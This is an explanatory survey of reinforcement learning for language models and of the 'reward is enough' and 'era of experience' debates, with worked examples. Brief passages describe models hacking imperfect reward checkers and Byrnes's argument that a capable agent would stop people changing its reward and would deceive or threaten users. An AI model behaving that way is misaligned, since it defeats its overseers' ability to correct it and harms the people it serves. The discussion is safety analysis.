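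Researchers try to separate the two explanations with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. Suppose there are two such problems, and RL raises the chance per try to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 5% to 30%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

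Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version did when each had 128 tries. In a separate training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell. The six RL algorithms they compared gave similar results.

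A model with hundreds of tries might get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a school-level set, and to five of six from AIME, though six is a small sample. Programming problems showed the same trend and are better evidence, because a guess almost never passes all the tests.

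They also tested distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. A small model distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every $k$, so pass@k can detect new ability when a model has gained some.

Still, pass@k can make RL look less useful than it is. A student who solves a problem once in 500 attempts doesn't know how to solve it in any ordinary sense, and teaching that student to solve it half the time would be a real achievement. A user without an answer key also can't tell which of 256 answers is right.

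### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change the result. In 2025, a team at NVIDIA working on a project called ProRL reported that it could. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on tasks ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles. The penalty for moving away from the reference copy eventually held back learning, so the team periodically replaced the copy with a newer version of the model. Single-try scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on the puzzles.

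In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, later counted the problems that the ProRL models had gained or lost the ability to solve, allowing up to thousands of tries per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance can move a very hard problem from one list to the other, but it is unlikely to explain a ratio of more than three to one. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, which may have left less for RL to add.

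Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a reason why a model's reach might shrink at first and grow later. In simplified form, the expected push on an option $v$ is

$$\Delta z_v\ \propto\ \pi(v)\,\big(r(v)-\bar r\big)$$

where $z_v$ is the option's score before the softmax, $\pi(v)$ is its probability, $r(v)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward over all options. Suppose a model has three methods for a type of problem:

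| Method | Probability | Reward | Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common and fairly good | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.59 × (0.8 − 0.482) = 0.188 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 × (0 − 0.482) = −0.193 |
| Rare and best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.482) = 0.005 |

The best method's probability falls at first because its score rises more slowly than the common method's. Once the poor method has almost disappeared, the average reward climbs to just above 0.8. The common method's reward is then slightly below average, and training begins to favour the best method. This depends on the model trying the best method occasionally. If the chance of that were one in a million, groups of eight or 16 answers would almost never include it.

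### What the 2026 results add

The newest studies suggest that both sides were partly right, and that the effect of RL depends heavily on how often the base model succeeds before RL starts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. Most often, RL raised accuracy on one try but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. However, it could also expand a model's reach where the base model had rarely succeeded. The first two rows below are ProRL results from Wu and colleagues, and the third is from Cheng and colleagues.

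| Task | One try, before and after RL | Many tries, before and after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard graph colouring | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (2,048 tries) |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024 tries) |
| BoxNet, a planning puzzle | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% (1,024 tries) |

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes a base model's ability to carry out each step of a solution from its ability to combine the steps. In artificial tasks, small models that could do every step reliably still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training before RL on how to combine the steps made large gains possible.

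Another remedy is to reward partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5% chance of producing the target solution. RL failed when it rewarded only the complete solution, but rewarding each correct step raised success to nearly 50%. This shows that RL can go well beyond what the base model usually does, though someone has to know the correct steps to reward them.

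The strongest evidence for added ability comes from tasks with many turns, in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of tries grew. When both models chose an action from the same position, the RL-trained model made the better choice in only 46.8% of cases in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it made the better next choice about two thirds of the time. Starting from the same errors in the programming task, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The advantage shrank or disappeared when agents had only a few turns, because they had no time to recover.

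RL also expanded the range of problems a model could solve in a specialised programming task. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 tries, the version with RL solved 33 problems that the version without it could not, and missed only one that the other version could solve.

In single-answer mathematics, by contrast, RL may change surprisingly little. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model with 4 billion parameters attempt 120 AIME problems. Wherever its top-ranked next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they substituted the trained version's token. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RL. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. With the token substitutions,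 the base model also solved more problems within 256 tries than the RL-trained model did (67.5% against 61.4%).

Those few tokens have a disproportionate effect because each one changes everything the base model generates afterwards. Even so, the base model could evidently complete most of the task once a few key tokens had been chosen for it.

RL on language models mostly makes existing abilities reliable. It can also build new combinations of them if the model sometimes succeeds or is rewarded for intermediate steps. AlphaZero started from random play and progressed much further, and self-play explains a lot of the difference. Because its opponent was equally strong, it won often enough to get a useful reward at every level of skill. A language model gets no useful reward from a maths problem that is far too hard for it.

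### Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

If RL on mathematics teaches general reasoning, it should help in other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. Using only maths problems, they trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen model, and another by GRPO on its own attempts.

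| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning and RL both taught mathematics well, but supervised fine-tuning damaged several other abilities and RL did not. RL also changed the model's internal activity and word choices much less. This makes sense because a model that learns from its own answers doesn't have to adopt another model's way of writing.

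Not all of these gains come from transferred reasoning. The planning score rose more than sixfold with either method, but this seems to be more because the base model learned the expected answer format than because mathematics made it better at planning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short RL runs mainly improved formatting.

Cheng and colleagues later repeated the comparison on two model families and found less consistent results. RL always improved mathematics scores, but after training on the same problems, the Qwen and Gemma models' scores on many other tasks changed in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning hurt Gemma on every test outside mathematics. It did less harm to Qwen, and the fine-tuned Qwen beat the RL versions on GPQA Diamond. The example solutions used for fine-tuning came from a Qwen model, so some of the damage to Gemma probably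 came from imitating an unfamiliar style.

They explain the mixed results with a simplified model in which RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy. Under their assumptions, RL removes the strategies that the training problems don't favour and keeps the proportions among the rest. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new problem becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

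where $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities, $S$ is the set of strategies that training favours, and $M$ is the set that works on the new problem. Suppose the base model uses algebra 50% of the time, trial and error 30% and drawing a diagram 20%, and training favours the first two. If only trial and error works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to $0.3/0.8=37.5\%$. If only a diagram works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training would help with one problem and cause forgetting on the other.

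Transfer from RL does occur, but nobody can yet reliably predict it from the training subject. It is much broader than any transfer the Atari agents showed, mainly because one pre-trained network already handles all the subjects.

### When the reward is random

A 2025 experiment showed that the effect of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the base model. Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, given regardless of whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a popular set of maths problems, still rose by 21.4 points. Rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

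One explanation is that the clipping step in the RL algorithm strengthens the model's existing tendencies, and Qwen tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on these problems. Critics reply that this effect is too small to explain the improvement and that some models from other families improve too.

A second explanation is that Qwen's pre-training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the Qwen base model performs much worse with the standard chat format, so some of the apparent improvement may just be the model learning the format.

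Contamination is the most convincing of these explanations for the MATH-500 scores, but it may not explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two versions of an OLMo-2 model, from different stages of its development, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The results still differed, so some property of the model being trained must matter.

Much of the research on RL and reasoning, including work by Huan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, uses Qwen models. A gain by one Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence about RL in general. The evidence would be much stronger with a random-reward comparison, a second model family and a new benchmark.

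### How returns grow with computing power

Pre-training loss falls along a power law, but RL seems to behave differently. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fitted the share of correct answers better:

$$P(C)=P_0+\frac{P_{\max}-P_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the computing power spent on RL, $P_0$ is the starting score and $P_{\max}$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 1,000 GPU-hours and $B=1$. It reaches 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56.4% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in computing power adds about three points.

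Some changes to RL training raise the best performance a model can reach, while others only get it there sooner. A method that looks better in a short run may level off at a lower performance. A larger pre-trained model also helps. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters using only about a sixth of the RL computing power that the smaller model used. Better pre-training therefore complements RL by reducing the computing power it needs.

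Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to performance on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so a predicted ceiling applies to that kind of problem and is little evidence of how well the training transfers to other kinds. Cheng and colleagues found that such curves predicted later performance well for some combinations of training data and test subject and poorly for others.

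A model has not always reached its limit when its performance stops improving during training. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress stalled after thousands of steps, and proposes sampling many more answers per problem. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, and accuracy rose from 30% to 40.8%.

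### What the combination achieves, and where checking runs out

All the leading public models now combine large-scale pre-training with RL, and they score far higher than R1 did in January 2025. Genewein and colleagues give examples of what AI systems did in 2026. The systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an external force, can blow up in finite time. They translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

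The list doesn't separate the contribution of RL from that of pre-training or of the software around the models, and companies rarely publish the ablations that would. But these are all areas where a computer can check much of the work, by verifying a proof, running tests or trying out an attack. That is where RL with verifiable rewards should help most. (DeepMind's AlphaProof exploited the same property of formal proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad.)

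*DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and calls scaling up pure RL on such tasks an open challenge. DeepSeek trained a reward model for R1's helpfulness on preferences from another language model. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

Automatic checkers also make errors, but a model can exploit an error only if it happens to produce an answer that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* notes that some weak models don't hack their checkers simply because they never produce such an answer. A checker that is good enough for today's model may therefore fail on a stronger one.

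Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that a shortage of checkable signals from the real world now limits progress as much as computing power does. They give the example of an AI agent that buys goods in six steps, from finding suppliers to confirming delivery. If the websites and services it relies on respond correctly 90% of the time at each step, all six steps succeed only 53% of the time. They propose training agents in commercial supply systems, where payments clear and shipments arrive. A delivered parcel is a much harder reward to fake than a high score from another network. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which runs such systems, and they offer an argument rather than an experiment.

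Checking a model's output in the real world is often slow. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took too long, and R1 improved only slightly on its predecessor in that area. Faster computers and better infrastructure can fix this for software, but they can't do much for a new drug or a school curriculum, where results may take years and each attempt produces a single reward.

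## 2021–2026: The claim that reward and experience are enough

Language models learn first from human text and then from reward. Some RL researchers think this relies too heavily on human text. They expect general intelligence to come from an agent that learns by trial and error in a rich environment. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind, made the boldest version of this case in *Reward is enough* (2021). They proposed that intelligent abilities exist because they help an agent obtain reward.

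One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well it must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places. It also needs some social skill, because it can protect its store by bluffing other squirrels about where the nuts are. Another is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot needs sight and dexterity, but it will also do better if it can follow a conversation that hints at a coming mess, or persuade young children to make less of one.

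The argument combines three claims, and people often accept one while doubting another:

- A designer can express any goal as a reward. This is Sutton's older "reward hypothesis", which Silver and colleagues distinguish from their own.
- Earning as much reward as possible in a rich environment requires general intelligence.
- Learning algorithms that people can actually build will get that far.

### Can a reward express any goal?

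In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, tested the reward hypothesis for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and action. They proved that no such reward can express certain tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the agent knows only its position.

A small example shows why. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. The designer wants one press of each colour, in either order. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the rewards in the two rooms,

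$$\big[r_1(\text{red})+r_2(\text{blue})\big]+\big[r_1(\text{blue})+r_2(\text{red})\big]=\big[r_1(\text{red})+r_2(\text{red})\big]+\big[r_1(\text{blue})+r_2(\text{blue})\big]$$

The left side is the total reward for the two sequences the designer wants, and the right side is the total for the two she doesn't want. If each wanted sequence earns 10, the unwanted ones earn 20 together, so at least one of them earns 10 or more.

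The designer can easily fix this problem by including a memory of the first button pressed in the agent's situation, then rewarding the agent for pressing the other colour. Abel and colleagues also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a bigger problem for a general agent, because a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write the right reward in advance.

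Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. Under their assumptions, a reward of the usual kind can express the goal if and only if the preferences obey five rules:

- Completeness: the preferences rank any two prospects, or treat them as equally good.
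- Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories can shrink the difference in value between them but can't reverse it.

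The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. In symbols, the new rule is

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

where $u$ is the value of a history, $t\cdot A$ is history $A$ with event $t$ in front of it, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. The button task breaks this rule. Blue is the better second press after red, but the worse one after blue.

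Sutton's hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet strict rules of consistency. The hardest rule to accept may be completeness, which requires that for any two outcomes, either one is preferred or both are equally good. Some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy cannot always be compared, which is different from being indifferent between them.

### One number and many objectives

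Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, objected that a single number is a poor way to represent several conflicting objectives. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 10 |

If speed has a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$, the balanced route always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. So no choice of weights will select the balanced route, even if every customer prefers it.

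But a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the reward is the lower of a route's two marks, the balanced route gets 4 and the others get zero. Strict priorities are harder to express as a single number. "Safety first, however slow" breaks the continuity rule, and "as fast as possible while expected harm stays under a limit" can break independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals fall outside their account of rational preferences. A critic could instead conclude that the account is too narrow. In practice, though, a very large penalty for harm may approximate these goals well enough.

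Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, and the importance of each changes from moment to moment. Silver and colleagues can account for this because they count an agent's body as part of its environment, so the reward for food can depend on how hungry the agent is. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproductive success, and that a single reward could produce learning, imitation and some use of language.

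Their practical case for separate rewards is stronger. If an agent has learned how its actions affect speed and safety separately, it can adapt almost immediately when its owner's priorities change, and it can explain which trade-off it made. An agent that has only received one combined number has to learn again. This doesn't rule out building a general agent with a single reward, but it suggests that doing so may be inconvenient.

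### Does a simple reward demand general intelligence?

Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward hardly matters. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn how tides move pebbles, recruit people to help, invent machinery and eventually set up a company.

Their squirrel is an awkward example, however. Real squirrels live in the same world as people and need food just as much, yet they have never learned to talk. Silver and colleagues could answer that a squirrel does not come close to maximising its food, and that one able to negotiate with people would eat better. That is probably true, but it means a rich world and a reward don't alone determine how general an agent becomes. It also depends greatly on the learner, which their main hypothesis does not specify.

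In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point, because if the highest possible reward requires some ability, then an agent that earns that reward has the ability by definition. Silver and colleagues also make the more substantial prediction that abilities will emerge together, already working as a whole, from almost any reward.

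Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them from wins and losses alone. But Go gives no reward for anything outside Go, and Silver and colleagues admit that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face. Lecture slides from McGill University describe their paper as a thought experiment, which seems right.

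### Could a practical learner get there?

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. The pebble collector could find its first pebbles by wandering along a beach, but it would earn no reward by asking for help until it could speak. If it chose words at random from a list of 1,000, its chance of producing a particular ten-word request would be one in $10^{30}$.

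They answer that an agent can learn from much more than the reward. It can predict what it will see next, watch what others do, and use a value function to recognise progress early. They also concede that some knowledge must come before experience, since a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn. A machine would get such knowledge from its designers, as the gazelle got it from evolution.

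Pre-training on human text supplies such knowledge very effectively. Silver and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection of data would be enough by itself. For example, recordings of squirrels gathering nuts won't show how to build a nut harvester. The later success of RL on language models fits this view, although those models had already been pre-trained.

Raia Hadsell, who had asked where the reward would come from, said on DeepMind's podcast that rewards are hard to design and that she struggled to imagine a single one "so all-consuming that it would drive learning everything else". Silver replied that almost any reward might work. He suggested that some AIs could learn to control satellites and others to sail boats or play chess, each developing the abilities it needed. That makes the reward easier to choose but gives up some of the original promise, because a system that sails very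 well could still be narrow. Even Precup told The Next Web that it was "not clear at all" whether RL would be the only technology that contributes to AGI.

### The era of experience

In 2025 Silver and Sutton turned the argument into a research plan in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that AI systems have nearly exhausted the best human data, and that imitation can't produce discoveries people haven't made. They want agents to generate most of their own data by acting in the world, and they propose four changes.

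- Agents would learn in long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, might follow one person's sleep and exercise for months and accept short-term costs for a long-term benefit.
- They would have grounded actions and observations, which means operating computers, telescopes or laboratory robots as well as exchanging text.
- They would have grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward comes from someone who has eaten the cake.
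- They would develop ways of reasoning that don't copy human thought. An AI trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and it could correct such mistakes only by testing its ideas against the world.

Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more through RL, and later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond human data, but it comes from a field where a computer can check a proof almost at once.

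Most of the rewards Silver and Sutton have in mind arrive much more slowly. They suggest exam results as a reward for a language tutor. A student who sits an exam every three months would supply four rewards a year, far too few for current RL methods to learn much from one student. Silver and Sutton recognise that real-world trials take time, but they discuss this mainly as a natural brake on AI self-improvement, although it would also slow the agent's ordinary learning.

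They also want users to be able to choose an agent's goals. A neural network would turn a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on measurements, then adjust that reward according to the user's feedback. In its simplest form, the reward might be

$$r=c_1\times\text{thousands of steps}+c_2\times\text{hours of sleep}$$

Suppose the network begins with $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0$. A day with 12,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 12, and a day with 8,000 steps and eight hours of sleep scores 8. The assistant pushes the user to walk more, and the user complains of exhaustion. The network then changes $c_1$ to 0.5 and $c_2$ to 1. The two days now score 11 and 12, so the assistant favours rest, and a few complaints have changed the goal of a large amount of automatic learning.

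### Byrnes's objection

Vamplew and colleagues had noticed that the pebble collector resembles a thought experiment in AI safety, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth. Silver answered on DeepMind's podcast that an agent with an adjustable reward would change course once the paperclips began to distress people. He added that making such a system safe would need an enormous amount of research.

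Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks this leaves the central problem unsolved. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable agent maximising its current reward would anticipate people's attempts to change that reward and have a reason to stop them. An agent seeking high ratings from its user can get them by deceiving or threatening the user as well as by helping. Better measurements don't remove this incentive, because the agent's goal is still to improve the measurement, not the person's welfare.

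According to Byrnes, nobody knows how to write a reward of this kind that would produce an agent that truly cares about people. It may be possible, since most people have innate drives that make them care about others, but neuroscientists don't understand those drives well enough to copy them. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls for research devoted to the problem.

*Reward Is Not Enough* argues that a single reward can give an agent conflicting incentives. A young bird learning to sing should get more reward for a better song. But the bird also has to decide whether to practise or look for food, and practice is most useful when it sings badly. A reward that teaches it to sing well may therefore discourage it from practising when it most needs to. One solution is to use separate rewards for learning how to sing and for deciding when to practise.

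Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that RL agents could become extremely capable, which is why he worries about their rewards. Silver and Sutton expect people can correct a bad reward by trial and error, though they acknowledge this gives no guarantee. Their approach seems workable for an agent that users can easily monitor and switch off, but it is much less convincing for the superhuman agents they predict.

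### The big world and loss of plasticity

Sutton has another reason for wanting agents to learn throughout their lives. His "big world" argument, developed with Khurram Javed, is that the world is far larger and more complicated than any agent inside it. An agent can't store the right response to every situation in advance, so it must keep learning about the part of the world it is in.

Suppose a world contains a million useful facts, an agent can hold 1,000 of them, and each place it visits requires 500. An agent with a fixed random selection will know, on average, only 0.5 of the 500 facts it needs in each place. An agent that replaces old facts with local ones can eventually know all 500. Replacing facts helps even if the world never changes, because the agent keeps moving.

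A language model can look facts up or use information in its prompt without changing its weights, so the argument doesn't prove that the weights have to keep changing. Silver and Sutton count adaptation within a prompt as a form of learning from experience. But prompts have limited room, and an agent that works for years would have to store what it learns somewhere else.

Standard deep learning is poorly suited to this, as Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network can achieve. The network had lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting old skills, which elastic weight consolidation guards against, because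 the network did badly on the task it had just trained on.

Several changes accompany the loss. Some units stop responding to any input, the weights grow large, and the remaining units become less varied. A new network doesn't have these problems because its weights start out small and random. Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues proposed, therefore keeps adding a little of that randomness. It tracks the usefulness of each unit $i$ with

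$$u_i\leftarrow\eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer, and $\eta$ controls how slowly the average changes. A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer ignores it. The algorithm occasionally replaces one of the least useful units, giving it new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb the network's current output. New units get a period of protection in which to become useful. With 500 units in a layer and a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 20 steps.

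With continual backpropagation, accuracy stayed high over 5,000 tasks. The method also helped a simulated four-legged robot keep walking as the friction of the ground changed, while a standard RL algorithm eventually failed. But the experiments used small networks, and some simpler methods that keep weights small also reduced the problem. Continual backpropagation also doesn't prevent forgetting, so it provides only part of what a lifelong learner would need.

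### Learning without human examples

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how far a language model can improve without any human-written practice problems. One model both invents programming tasks and solves them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The tasks involve predicting a program's output, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing a program that fits some examples. The model's reward for inventing a task is

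$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-\bar s & \text{if } 0<\bar s<1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar s$ is the share of its attempts that succeed. A task that it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while an impossible task or one that it always solves earns nothing. The model therefore has a reason to invent tasks just within its reach, much as self-play gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength.

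A 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, although its RL training used only coding problems. The gain in mathematics is a useful example of transfer. But "zero" refers only to the practice problems, since the model had already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained much less, and Qwen models have responded unusually well to other kinds of RL, including RL with random rewards.

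DiscoRL removes a different human contribution, the learning rule. Researchers wrote TD learning, Q-learning and PPO by hand. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues instead used a network, the meta-network, to discover a rule. Many agents play games, and the meta-network receives their recent actions, predictions and rewards and determines how to update each agent. Gradient descent then adjusts the meta-network to produce more of the updates that lead to higher scores. The agents also make some predictions with no predefined meaning, which the meta-network can use for something other than a value function to help them learn.

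The rule DiscoRL discovered on 57 Atari games beat all existing rules on those games, including MuZero's. It also did well on several sets of games that were not used to discover it, which suggests that the rule is general. Each agent still had to learn its own game, so DiscoRL is better evidence that machines can improve RL than that RL produces an agent with broad abilities. It may also weaken the complaint that current algorithms learn too slowly, since people may no longer have to find better ones themselves.

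### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver now leads Ineffable Intelligence, a London company built on these ideas. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer and reports that it will use Google's cloud to build RL "superlearners". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company was valued at $5 billion by September. It aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Oh is among its cofounders.

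Oak Lab is another 2026 venture based on learning from experience. In 2025 Sutton presented OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), his own design for an agent that learns this way. An OaK agent would set itself smaller problems, learn a way of behaving (an option) to solve each one, learn what each option leads to, and use that knowledge to plan. The design depends on neural networks that can learn reliably for as long as the agent runs, which Sutton considers an unsolved problem.

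It isn't clear that either venture has published experimental results. Ineffable's valuation shows that investors take the thesis seriously, but a persuasive test would be whether an agent that starts with little or no human data can become competent at many unrelated tasks.

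## 2024–2026: Video, world models and robots

An agent that learns from experience needs a lot of it, and gathering it in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous. A world model, which predicts what would happen after each action, could supply much of the practice instead. MuZero learned a separate world model for each game. Since 2024, laboratories have trained much broader world models on video, and some of their developers argue that general intelligence is impossible without a world model.

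### The argument from the physical world

The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions there first. Demis Hassabis made a similar argument about AI in January 2026. He told Kantrowitz, in the interview *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that he thought a world model would be "essential for AGI", because a system needs one to make long-term plans in the real world. He sees video generators as a step towards one, since he thinks a generator that produces 10 or 20 seconds of realistic liquids and moving objects has some intuitive grasp of physics.

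Hassabis's example of long-term planning is someone who studies for four years to get a better job in ten. This is an odd choice because the plan depends much more on universities and employers than on physics, and people have written a lot about both. His other example, a robot that simulates many possible movements before choosing one, is more convincing. He is still sure that large pre-trained models will be a key component of AGI, and asks only whether AGI will need anything else.

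Yann LeCun is more pessimistic about language models. He thinks they are useful but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He says a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In late 2025 he left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

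He has put numbers on this in his talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that much text, but a small child has already seen about the same amount of data.

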